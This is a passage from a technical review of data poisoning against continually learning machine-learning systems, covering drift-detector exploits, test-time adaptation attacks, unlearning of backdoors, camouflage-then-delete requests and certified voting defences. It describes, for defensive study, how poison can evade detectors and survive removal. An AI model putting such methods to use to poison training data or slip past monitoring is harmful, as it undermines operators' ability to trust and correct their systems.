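*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. Its statistical test detected a known attack, in which altered training images make a model misclassify one chosen picture, and discarded little good data. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. The test examined a fixed set of images, CIFAR-10, so it did not have to allow for legitimate data that change from month to month.

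Detection can also come too late. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studied simulated robots under gradual drift. Below a certain strength, the robots absorbed the drift and no detector registered it. With stronger drift, a one-legged hopping robot fell within about 30 steps, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data to react. At one setting, the robot fell after 25 steps on average and no detector reacted. These figures are for drift in general, but an attacker who understood the system could aim for the range in which it fails before any detector reacts.

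### Information from outside the data stream

The limit on detection applies to the data the detector examines. A defender can improve the chance of detection by adding information that the attacker cannot control, because P and Q then have to match on that information too.

The simplest addition is a sample whose labels the defender trusts. The mail service could pay staff to check a random selection of the messages users report. If a fifth of the reports are false, 50 checks will almost certainly find at least one. If 1% are false, 50 checks will miss them all about 60% of the time, and it would take about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. Finding one would prove little, because honest users also make mistakes. To recognise an attack, the service would have to notice a rise in the error rate, which takes many more checks. Trusted samples are therefore much better at exposing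 a burst than a slow attack.

Provenance adds information about where each example came from. Reports of a real scam campaign usually come from thousands of unrelated accounts, while a single attacker's reports may come from a few hundred accounts opened in the same week. The service can then reject the suspicious reports even if their text is identical to honest ones. DARPA mentions cryptographic signing as one way to make these records hard to forge. A signature identifies the sender but does not show that the data is true, so it cannot stop an attacker who has taken over an honest user's account.

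Operators also need provenance to make use of the moving-mean formula. The limit νr/(1 − ν) protects a detector only if ν stays small, and operators cannot keep it small without knowing which readings share a source. If each account is capped at 1% of the readings, someone who controls 50 accounts can still supply half of them.

Independent sensors allow a third kind of check. If an attacker slowly raises a thermometer's readings, a meter on the heater's power supply will show that energy use has not risen. The attacker then has to falsify both readings in a way that fits the physics. Rubinstein and colleagues used the same reasoning to rule out attackers who submit false traffic reports, since reports from neighbouring parts of the network could expose the compromised router. The check fails if both instruments send their data through a single controller that the attacker has taken over.

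### Drift detectors under attack

Many systems that learn from data streams already include a drift detector, software that recognises change by monitoring a classifier's recent errors or statistics of the incoming data. At the first signs of change, the detector issues a warning and the system starts to train a replacement classifier on recent examples. If the change continues, the replacement takes over.

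*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes several ways to exploit this arrangement. An attacker can fake a change when none is happening, so that the system discards a good classifier and trains a new one on false data. During a real change, the attacker can send contradictory examples that slow the adaptation. If experts label only the examples that look new, the attacker can use up their time with meaningless ones that do. This last attack is a problem for the trusted samples described above, unless the service selects them at random.

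Korycki and Krawczyk tested five standard drift detectors and a new one of their own on 12 streams, each with one million to 9.6 million examples. Half the streams were artificial, and the others included network intrusions, physics measurements and readings from office sensors. All six detectors worked with the same kind of classifier.

In the first test, the researchers mislabeled a random 5% to 25% of the examples. With 5% or 10% mislabeled, every detector still gave acceptable results. As the share rose, classifiers using the standard detectors approached random guessing on many streams. In the second test, the researchers inserted 10 to 100 blocks of artificial examples, each block with a consistent false pattern. With enough blocks, classifiers using any of the five standard detectors did worse than random guessing.

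Each block held 250 examples, so even 100 blocks made up only 2.5% of the shortest streams and 0.3% of the longest. That is a surprisingly large effect for so little data. A false alarm can explain why a classifier fails for a while, but it does not easily explain why the classifier stays below chance when nearly all the data that follow are unpoisoned. Another group should replicate the finding before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

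The new detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent examples and reports drift when the trend in its errors changes. One protection reduces the influence of extreme examples on training, which helped most against wrong labels. The other models noise in the inputs and switches off the parts of the network that seem to be receiving it, which helped most against false patterns. The detector ranked first on all 12 streams in both tests. It also ranked first when only 5% to 30% of examples had labels.

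The rankings are easier to use than the scores behind them. Korycki and Krawczyk define their robustness score as the share of performance lost under attack, so lower scores should be better, but they treat higher scores as better throughout.

A larger weakness is that the attacks used in the tests flipped labels at random or inserted ready-made patterns, and none adjusted the poison to pass the new detector's noise model. Korycki and Krawczyk expect attacks to come and go and to affect a small part of the stream, while real change makes up a steadily growing share of it. The limit on detection makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. But slow poisoning also makes up a steadily growing share of the stream, so a detector built on this assumption may mistake it for real change.

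### Models that adapt to unlabelled inputs

In test-time adaptation, a trained model adjusts to the inputs it receives in use, without any labels. For example, a model trained on clear pictures may have to adapt to fog. One common method changes the model's weights to make its predictions on the new inputs more confident. Another uses the current batch of inputs to recalculate the averages with which the network rescales its internal signals. Neither method checks the inputs it adapts to, and without labels the operator cannot measure whether errors are rising.

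*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2023) showed that a few malicious inputs can change a model's answers on other people's unaltered inputs, which cannot happen with a frozen model. For example, suppose an internal signal averages 0 over honest inputs, and a batch of 200 contains 10 malicious inputs for which it is 20. The batch average is then 1, so the rescaling step subtracts 1 from the signal for every honest input in the batch, which may change some of the answers.

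Wu and colleagues explored two ways to reduce the risk. The operator can start from a model that has had adversarial training, or estimate the batch averages with a method that gives extreme values less influence, much as Rubinstein and colleagues did with medians. The US National Science Foundation, an Army research institute and Princeton University programmes supported the work, and its acknowledgements do not mention DARPA.

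Later researchers questioned how realistic the early attacks were. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) objects that some of them required the model's current weights, which an outsider could hardly know when the model changes with every batch. It also argues that every query should count toward the attack budget, including harmless ones sent only to learn about the model, so probing leaves fewer queries for poison. The paper proposes new attack objectives for attackers with partial knowledge and this stricter budget.

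An operator might also have noticed the early attacks, because they lowered accuracy in general or caused errors across a whole class of inputs. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that causes errors only on inputs with a chosen trigger, while the model's other predictions stay close to normal. The result resembles a backdoor, but the attacker plants it through inputs the model receives in use, without touching the original training data or weights. When causing the errors conflicts with concealing the attack, its design favors the errors, so an operator who compares the adapting model with a frozen copy may still see some difference.

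## Removing what an attacker has taught

An operator may discover an attack weeks after it began, through a detector, a user's complaint or a tip-off. Blocking the attacker's accounts stops new poisoned data, but the model has already learned from the old data.

### Why deleting the data is not enough

The detector described earlier stores a normal temperature of 50 degrees and moves it a tenth of the way toward each new reading. One false reading of 60 raises the stored temperature to 51. After 30 genuine readings, only 0.9³⁰ of that extra degree remains, or about 0.04 degrees. An engineer who then subtracted the whole degree would make the detector worse. The right correction is about 0.04 degrees, which the engineer can calculate because each update multiplies any earlier error by 0.9.

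No such shortcut exists for a neural network. In the notation used earlier, the weights after a poisoned batch z* and 30 honest batches are

θ₃₁ = U(… U(U(θ₀, z*), z₁) …, z₃₀)

Deleting z* from the archive does not change these weights. Subtracting the step z* caused does not work either. Gradient descent calculates each step from the current weights, so the poison also altered all 30 later steps. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the reasons removal is hard, and adds that nobody has an efficient way to measure how much one example contributed to a deep network's weights.

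The altered model may also have affected which data it learned from. Suppose the temperature detector ignores readings more than 2 degrees below its stored number. It would accept a genuine reading of 48.5 when the stored number is 50, but not after a false reading has raised that number to 51. Deleting the false reading later does not bring back the rejected one. Similarly, if a poisoned mail filter sends a courier's notices to the spam folder, few users will see them and report the mistake. The honest reports from those weeks will then include too few that mark the notices as legitimate. A service can reduce this problem by keeping a random sample of all mail, regardless of how the filter classified it.

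### What each remedy costs

Suppose the mail filter has been updated once a night for 300 nights. Each update takes 20 minutes, and a copy of the weights takes up 2 GB. After update 300, the engineers discover that a group of accounts has been sending false reports since update 271, so the last 30 updates were trained on poisoned data.

The engineers can return to the copy they saved after update 270, delete the false reports from the next 30 days of mail, and run those updates again. This takes ten hours, compared with 100 hours to train from the start. If they save only weekly copies, the last clean one is from update 266 and they have to repeat 34 updates. In either case, the service must keep its mail for as long as poison might go unnoticed. If it uses replay, it also needs a clean copy of the buffer. The engineers must also date the attack correctly, because if it began at update 250,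 the copy from update 270 is already poisoned.

DARPA wants unlearning that avoids a full retrain, and going back to a saved copy already achieves this when the attack is recent.

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the work further by splitting the training data into separate parts called shards. The mail service could assign each account to one of ten shards, train a filter on each shard, and have the ten filters vote on every message. The filters share no updates, so one account's false reports can affect only one filter. The vote also limits the harm before anyone finds the poison, and some proofs rely on this. If all the poison is in one shard, the engineers repeat 30 updates on a tenth of the mail, which takes an hour. However, the service must store ten times as many copies and run ten filters on every message.

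| Remedy | Storage for copies | Work after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Train again from the start | None | 100 hours |
| Go back, nightly copies | 600 GB | 10 hours |
| Go back, weekly copies | 84 GB | 11 hours 20 minutes |
| Ten shards, nightly copies, poison in one shard | 6,000 GB | 1 hour |
| Ten shards, nightly copies, poison in all shards | 6,000 GB | 10 hours |
| Further gradient steps, using 10% of the original computing | None | 10 hours |

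An attacker with many accounts can remove the advantage of sharding. If a service assigns accounts at random to ten shards, ten malicious accounts affect 6.5 shards on average, and 30 affect 9.6. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the advantage disappears once the number of deletions exceeds about three times the number of shards. A service with good provenance records could put accounts that opened together in the same shard.

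Sharding can also reduce accuracy, because each model is trained on less data. With 20 shards and 50 saved stages in each, Bourtoule and colleagues removed eight examples from a set of shopping records 4.6 times faster than by full retraining, and lost less than two points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs that is much harder to classify, removing 39 examples was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs for which the model's five best guesses included the correct answer fell by 19 points. Starting from a pretrained model makes this loss much smaller. The researchers designed the method to remove people's personal data at their request, and explicitly did not address poisoning.

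The last remedy in the table, approximate unlearning, starts from the current weights and takes further gradient steps to undo the poison. Engineers can train on the remaining clean data and rely on the poison's effect fading. They can also use gradient ascent, which reverses the usual step to raise the model's error on the poisoned examples, or combine the two. In the example, approximate unlearning that uses 10% of the original computing takes as long as going back to a saved copy, and going back gives a more exact result. Approximate unlearning is more attractive when the poison is much older or the copies no longer exist.

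### When the operator has found all the poison

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight approximate unlearning methods under favourable conditions, giving each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the original training computation. The tests used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a small language model, GPT-2, trained to judge film reviews.

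One attack aimed to lower overall accuracy. The table shows the image classifier's accuracy after several of the methods had used their full allowance.

| Method | 1.5% of data poisoned | 2.5% of data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Continued training on clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB (imitates the old model on clean data, departs from it on poison) | 85.5% | 84.2% |
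| Continued training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining of the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent on the poison | 10% | 10% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Continued training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but three of the methods left the model worse than the attack had. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against this attack, but it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 84.2%, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. They let the attacker alter each image without limit, which they admit may be unrealistic.

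Continued training did much worse in another test, in which researchers added random noise to some training images and recorded it. The noise hardly affects accuracy, but a model trained on it responds to it slightly more than to fresh noise. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a test based on this response identified 2.8% of the noisy images before unlearning. Perfect unlearning would reduce this to 1%. The figure was still 2.8% after continued training, and 1.5% after a version of continued training that adds noise to each step. Most of the methods had appeared to work when checked with the standard test for leftover data. An operator could plant noisy examples to check an unlearning method before they need to use it.

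None of the eight methods fully removed targeted attacks or backdoors either. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations, which they tested on simple models. The first is that poison moves the weights farther than the same number of ordinary examples does, so undoing it takes more steps. The second is that poison moves the weights in a direction that clean data barely affect, so more training on clean data does little to reverse the change.

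Later work has found similar problems. *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the operator had identified all the poison, and found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found traces of deleted examples even without poisoning. Its unlearned models recognised slightly altered versions of those examples more often than retrained models did.

### When some of the poison remains unknown

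An operator will rarely find every poisoned example. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied abstention) tested this situation in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). They added a small white patch to 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and gave those images the wrong label. They then varied the share of the poisoned images that the operator had identified, from 10% to 100%.

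Even full retraining failed to remove the backdoor when the operator had identified 80% or less of the poison. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remained, and the new model learned the same trigger from them. Returning to a saved copy would have the same weakness, since the engineers would replay whatever poison they had missed. They are likely to miss some when the poisoning is slow, since screening missed most of the poison in the stealthy attacks on simulated robots.

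One method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), removed the backdoor when the operator had identified only 50 of the 500 poisoned images. It estimates each weight's importance much as elastic weight consolidation does, then shrinks the weights that matter far more to the poisoned examples than to the rest of the data. SSD lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to about 81.6%.

SSD failed completely when the researchers swapped labels between cats and dogs, because the resulting confusion was spread across many weights and there was no small set to shrink. The backdoor had depended on a few weights, some of them hundreds of times more important to the poison than to the other data. SSD also failed against Pawelczyk and colleagues' attacks, even when all the poison had been identified. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues name Meta, the Effective Ventures Foundation and British funders among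 their supporters, but not DARPA.

In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) reduced SSD's average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%, but the improved method has trouble with larger attacks. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) reports that when 2% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, Potion almost eliminated a backdoor and left accuracy at 95.3%. With 10% poisoned, accuracy fell to 18.2%.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain why some kinds of poison return so easily. A few leftover examples are enough to teach a backdoor again because they all share a trigger, but a leftover random mislabelling affects little beyond its own example. Their method has four steps:

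1. Add new, untrained units to the network.
2. Use the identified poison to remove its effect from the original weights, at some cost in accuracy.
3. Train on all the data again to restore accuracy, sending all the identified poison through one shared path in the new units. The path becomes a channel that also tends to absorb poison nobody has identified.
4. Discard the new units.

The researchers corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a backdoor, swapped classes or random labels, and averaged the results over tests in which 10% to 100% of the corrupted images had been identified. The model gave the correct label for 81% of the corrupted images after REM, 54% after full retraining and 35% with no unlearning. Ordinary accuracy stayed at about 90% in all three cases. But REM needs the whole training set, so a learner that discards its old data could not use it.

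All of these methods also assume that the operator has some poisoned examples to start from. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues assume that these are a random sample of the poison, as the mail service might get by checking random reports. A detector that catches only the crudest examples would give a less representative sample. *Delta-Influence* (2024) is meant for an operator who has only seen the model fail. It traces a failure back to the training examples that probably caused it, so the operator can remove them and retrain.

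### Unlearning in a stream

In *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025) found that after conventional unlearning, a model regained the ability to do deleted tasks as it learned new ones, and got worse at the tasks it was meant to keep. Their own method uses one network to generate the weights for each task. To delete a task, they train this network to produce noise instead of that task's weights, which requires no stored data. The method removes whole tasks, so a mail service could not use it to remove a few hundred false reports from the honest ones collected over a summer.

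*Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026) uses unlearning to keep a model current. Instead of retraining on the most recent data each time, the system removes the effect of outdated examples and then learns from new ones. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, under certain assumptions, its predictions come close to those of a retrained model with much less computation. The method addresses natural drift, and poisoned examples are harder to identify than outdated ones, which can easily be picked out by age.

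Neither project aimed to resist an attacker, and there appears to be no published test of a stream method against an attacker who knows how it removes data. The evidence from fixed datasets has a similar gap. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues tested REM on standard corruptions not designed to defeat it, and Goel, Prabhu and colleagues left attackers who know the removal method to future work.

### False deletion requests

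Attackers can also exploit the removal process. *FedMUA* (2025) describes an attack by Di and colleagues in which the attacker contributes poisoned data along with camouflage data that hide the poison's effect. The attacker later asks the operator to delete the camouflage, and the poison takes effect. Exact retraining gives no protection, because the new model learns from the poison without the data that masked it. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) reports a related attack in which unlearning more than doubled a backdoor's success rate in some cases.

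In other attacks, the attacker asks the operator to remove data the model never trained on. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) shows that such requests can badly damage a model if the operator does not check them, even when the attacker does not fully know the unlearning method. The operator can reject these requests by comparing a digital fingerprint of each submitted example with fingerprints of the training data. But *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes attackers who get past this check by asking the operator to delete genuine training examples that the model needs.

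An attacker may simply want to waste the operator's time. Some approximate unlearning methods estimate their own error and require full retraining when it grows too large. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld designed poisoned examples that increase this error when deleted. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), this triggers full retraining more often and cancels much of the saving from unlearning.

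A mail service that deletes reports it suspects are poisoned might also delete good data, because an attacker could imitate honest users closely enough to make the honest reports look malicious too. The service could test each repaired filter on a fixed set of known messages before using it, as Bursztein recommends for ordinary updates. This should reveal a general loss of accuracy, but probably not a backdoor.

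## What can be proved about a learner under attack

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction or raise error above a stated bound. It holds even if nobody finds the poison, whereas unlearning can start only after someone has noticed an attack. One well-developed kind of certificate relies on the same sharding and voting that reduced the computation needed for unlearning.

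### Counting votes

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) used the vote to prove a limit on how much an added message can affect the result. Suppose the mail service divides its archive into 250 parts and trains one filter on each. A fixed rule assigns each message to a part using only that message's content, so adding a message changes one part and can change only one filter's vote.

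Suppose 160 filters label a new message spam, 60 label it good mail and 30 label it advertising. The attacker does best by turning spam votes into votes for good mail, since each one closes the gap by two. The gap is 100, so 50 inserted messages can at most produce a tie, with 110 votes each. If the service settles ties in favour of spam, the message stays in the spam folder. In general, the vote withstands

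⌊(leader's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions. Here t is 0 if ties go to the leader and 1 if they go to the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. With the opposite tie rule, the guarantee in the example drops to 49. Altering a message already in the archive counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part, so the vote withstands only 25 alterations.

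The proof holds regardless of what the poisoned messages contain, what the attacker knows, or whether honest mail changes over time. But it requires training to be repeatable, and two training runs on the same data usually produce slightly different networks, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Levine and Feizi removed this randomness by sorting the examples in each part and fixing the random numbers used in training.

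The certificate guarantees only that the attack did not change the verdict, which may still be wrong. If filters trained on clean mail would have blocked a genuine invoice, the certificate guarantees that it will still be blocked. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does not fool unpoisoned models.

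Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test pictures still had a correct and guaranteed verdict.

| Dataset | Models | Training pictures per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
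| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Thousands of individually poor models classify digits well by voting, but on CIFAR-10 the guarantee covers nine pictures in 50,000, and the vote is right only 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for the networks in the unlearning experiments. Adding models can help only up to a point. It raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half the number of models, but each model learns from less data and the votes become more divided. The 160–60 vote in the mail example is therefore a generous assumption. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, the typical guarantee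 was a tenth of the one in that example.

Training time is a smaller problem. The 250 CIFAR-10 models took about two and a half hours in total to train on one graphics processor, and operators can train them in parallel. But operators also have to store all 250 models and run each one on every input.

The guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the pictures without their labels, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate and withstood 392 flipped labels. This method would suit an agency that takes its own aerial photographs and pays contractors to label them, but not a mail filter, because spammers write the messages as well as reporting them.

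GARD helped pay for this work. Levine and Feizi's acknowledgements list the reference number of DARPA's call for GARD proposals, along with grants from the National Science Foundation and NIST.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantees by letting each example reach several models in a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to be accurate, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Partition voting comes within a constant factor of this limit when its models use the most data-efficient learning method. If the conjecture is right, large improvements will have to come from models that learn from fewer examples. The label-only result fits this, since each of its models needed very few labels.

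### When the data keep arriving

Suppose the mail service keeps all its mail, retrains its filters as new messages arrive, and faces an attacker who adds one poisoned message a day. If the gap stays at 100 votes, the guarantee lasts 50 days. On day 51 the attack may still fail, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will. New honest mail does not extend the guarantee much, because 250 filters can never withstand more than 125 insertions.

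The service could add filters as the archive grows. If each filter needs 200 messages and the votes split in the same proportions, every 1,000 new messages would support five more filters. These would widen the gap by two votes, which is enough to withstand one more poisoned message. The guarantee would then last as long as the attacker supplied no more than one message in 1,000. However, changing the number of parts reassigns most of the archive, so the service would have to retrain nearly every filter. Filters trained on very old mail would also keep voting on this year's scams.

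The number of examples is a poor measure of an attacker's effort when one person can open hundreds of accounts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the attacker's time instead. They assume that every example has a date the attacker cannot forge, though the attacker may delay other people's examples and choose when to submit their own. An attack's earliness is the time from its first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and its duration is the time from its first poisoned example to its last. Within limits on both, the attacker may insert or delete any number of examples.

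Their defence trains a new model in each period, using only recent data, and the latest models vote. Suppose the mail service trains one filter a month on that month's mail, and the last 24 filters vote. If 18 label a message spam and four label it good mail, an attack lasting seven months can affect seven filters and at worst produce an 11–11 tie. If ties go to spam, the message is still labelled spam, however many messages the attacker sent. Training each filter on three months of mail would weaken this guarantee, because an attack lasting only five months could then affect seven filters.

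Wang and Feizi tested the idea on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 71 months, which models sorted into 41 news categories. The models for each month learned only from earlier months, and the researchers tested them on the last 35 months. Each model was a single trainable layer on top of a pretrained language model. One such model, trained on the latest month, was right 54.1% of the time. A vote of 24 monthly models was nearly as accurate, and for a sizable share of the headlines, no attack that had started within the previous eight to 11 months could change the predicted category. For attacks that could have occurred at any time, the same guarantee covered those lasting up to six to nine months.

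This defence adds little computation to training, because a service that updates its model every month already trains one new model a month. It has to run 24 models on each input, but they can share the pretrained part, which accounts for most of the computation. Wang and Feizi name GARD among their funders.

### Patient attackers and honest change

An attack that lasts more than a year reaches more than half of the 24 filters, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee based on time. A guarantee against a limited number of poisoned messages is still possible, because each message reaches only one monthly filter. Wang and Feizi point out that their method also provides this guarantee. The 18–4 vote withstands any seven poisoned messages, whenever they arrived, but a patient attacker could easily send more.

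A service could strengthen the guarantee by dividing each month's mail among ten filters, so that 240 filters vote. If the votes split in the same way, 180 to 40, the verdict withstands either seven months of unlimited poisoning or 70 poisoned messages spread over the whole two years. An attacker who sends one poisoned message every 11 days stays below the 70-message limit. This guarantee does not run out, unlike the one for the ever-growing archive, because each filter is retired after two years, along with the effects of any poisoned mail it learned from. However, each filter learns from only a tenth as much mail, and the CIFAR-10 results show how quickly that can reduce accuracy.

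Retirement removes the poison only if the service trains every filter from scratch. If it started each month's filter from the previous month's weights, as in online learning, poison could pass from one filter to the next and the proof would fail. Temporal voting can learn from a stream, but it loses old knowledge as filters retire. If nobody sends a lottery scam for two years, no filter that still votes will have been trained on one.

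It also responds slowly to some legitimate changes. An 18–4 verdict that withstands seven months of poisoned mail also withstands seven months of accurate reports. Suppose a courier redesigns its delivery notices and the existing filters vote 18 to four to block them. Even if every new filter recognises the notices as genuine, the verdict may take eight months to change. The more old filters agree on the wrong answer, the longer the delay. This is a serious drawback for DARPA, which wants quick adaptation.

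### Attackers who react to each update

Proofs based on voting work because the models are trained separately. In online learning, each update starts from the result of the last, so a proof has to account for poisoning that carries over from earlier updates. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) does this for an attacker who sees every update and chooses the next poisoned example in response.

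They assume that each new example has a fixed probability ε of coming from the attacker, and that the attacker must choose it from a limited range. Otherwise, it comes from an honest distribution that does not change. The proof uses a function λ, which measures how much future damage the current weights already contain. If, for every possible setting of the weights θₜ and every permitted attack,

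expected λ(θₜ₊₁) − λ(θₜ) + error(θₜ) ≤ B

then the long-run average error cannot exceed B. Any error the learner makes now has to be covered by B or by a fall in λ, and λ cannot keep falling forever.

The temperature detector, which moves its stored number a tenth of the way toward each new reading, shows how this works. Suppose honest readings are exactly 50 degrees, one reading in ten comes from the attacker on average, and the attacker can send at most 60. Let x be the number of degrees by which the stored number is too high, and let λ = 10x. After the next reading, the expected value of x is at most 0.9x + 0.1, so the expected value of λ is at most 9x + 1. Subtracting the old λ and adding the current error gives

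(9x + 1) − 10x + x = 1

The average error therefore cannot exceed one degree. A crude attacker who always sends 60 already causes about that much error, so timing the attack carefully and observing the detector gain the attacker nothing more.

Bose and colleagues searched by computer for the λ that gives the lowest bound. They applied the method to estimating averages and to linear classifiers, whose inputs they reduced to 30 features. The classifiers separated pairs of digits, clothing items or photographs, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. Another test used people's ratings of how helpful and correct a language model's answers were. The attacks they tried on the image classifiers always did less damage than the certificate allowed, as the proof predicts.

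Researchers can also use the certificate to choose the learning rate and how strongly to hold the weights near zero. Bose and colleagues chose these settings by adding a model's ordinary loss to a multiple of its certified loss under attack, using other pairs of classes as practice data. A larger multiple produces a safer learner that may fit honest data less well. Some poorly chosen settings gave the classifiers weak certificates and also left them exposed to real attacks.

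A bound on the long-run average still allows short periods of serious error, such as a week in which a mail filter loses invoices. Because the probability is fixed, the bound also doesn't cover an attacker who saves up all their messages for one night. The assumption that the distribution of honest data never changes is an even greater obstacle to real use. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work, and their calculation for classifiers grows with the number of examples and the number of features.

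### Following every possible training run

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) bounds the effect of poisoned data on a neural network without changing how the network learns. Alongside ordinary training, the method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each step, it calculates how far an attacker could push the update, given any weights within the current limits and a fixed number of poisoned examples in the batch, and widens the limits to include every possible result. If a prediction is the same for all weights within the final limits, no permitted attack can change it.

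The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the training and poisons examples in every batch, as in a persistent attack on a data stream. One version assumes a limit on how much the attacker can alter each example. Another allows the attacker to insert any examples, but requires the operator to cap each example's effect on the update.

These limits can become much wider than the range an attacker could really reach. Suppose the temperature detector now learns from batches of ten readings, and the attacker can alter one reading in each batch by up to 10 degrees. The batch average is then wrong by at most one degree, so the stored number can never be wrong by more than one degree either. But if w is the distance from the true value to either limit, each step of the interval calculation changes it to

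1.1w + 0.1

After ten batches the limits are 1.6 degrees from the true value, and after 30 they are 16.4 degrees away. The calculation combines the lowest possible stored number with an update based on the highest possible one, even though the detector stores only one number at a time. Simple algebra removes this error for a thermometer, but removing it for a neural network is much harder. This method also never narrows the interval, however much honest data arrives, so a learner that runs for years would eventually have no useful guarantee.

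Sosnin and colleagues report that useful bounds often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The bounds loosen quickly as networks get deeper and are weaker for problems with many classes. Computing the bounds typically less than doubles training time. In a comparison on handwritten digits with flipped labels, partition voting with 3,000 models gave guarantees at least as strong as theirs in every setting.

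Their most relevant test used a classifier of retinal scans. They first trained it without examples of drusen, a kind of deposit in the eye, and then trained only its last layers on batches of 6,000 scans. Half the scans in each batch showed drusen and might be mislabelled. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 scans per batch could be mislabelled. Below that number, the operator knows that training on the suspect data did not make the model less accurate on the test scans. Another test adjusted the last layers of a network that steers a car, using video with difficult lighting.

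### How close this comes to "verifiable mechanisms"

| Work | What the attacker may do | What the proof limits | Largest or most realistic tests | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | Insert or delete a set number of examples | Changes to a given prediction | 60,000 digits; small photographs | Hundreds of models; low accuracy on photographs |
| Wang and Feizi | Poison any amount of data for a limited time | Changes to a given prediction | 71 months of headlines | Several models per prediction; slow response to some honest changes |
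| Bose and colleagues | Supply a fixed share of examples, reacting to each update | Long-run average loss | Linear models with 30 features | A large calculation; possible loss of accuracy |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Poison a set number of examples in every batch | All reachable weights, and so accuracy | Small networks; last layers of larger ones | Up to about twice the training time; bounds that loosen as training goes on |

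In its challenge on compromised training data, DARPA asks for ways to "verifiably bound the influence of potentially compromised data subsets". Partition voting already does this for small models. The continual-learning challenge also requires the bound to last while the system keeps adapting to a changing world. None of the four methods achieves this. The voting proofs hold when honest data change, but they guarantee only that the attacker has not altered the outcome of the vote. Bose and colleagues bound the loss itself for as long as the system runs, but only if honest data stay the same.

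A proof that combined these strengths would need to assume a limit on how fast honest data can change, because otherwise an attacker could imitate a legitimate change exactly. A project could propose a limit for a particular system, such as the rate at which a sensor ages, and use it to prove a bound. The result would be narrower than DARPA's wording suggests but much easier to check.

Model size is another obstacle, because few organisations could train a large language model 250 times. Organisations would probably train small additions to one shared model instead, as Wang and Feizi did. The proof would then cover only the additions, and a backdoor in the shared model could affect every vote. DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of the internet-scale data used to train such models.

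Every certificate also assumes a limit on the size of the attack, and this limit cannot be verified mathematically. A guarantee against 50 poisoned messages is of little use to a service that cannot tell whether it has received 50 or 5,000. Provenance can help by letting the service set the limit in accounts instead of messages. If the mail service assigns messages to filters by account instead of by content, a 160–60 vote withstands 50 malicious accounts, however many messages each one sends. However, one attacker may control more than 50 accounts.

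Partition voting does well on the weaker meaning of "verifiable", a record that an outside inspector can check. Training is repeatable, so an inspector could pick a few of the 250 filters at random, retrain them from the stored data and confirm that the results match. The inspector could then work out the guarantee for a message by counting the filters' votes on it. Auditing an online learner would take much longer because its current weights depend on every earlier update.

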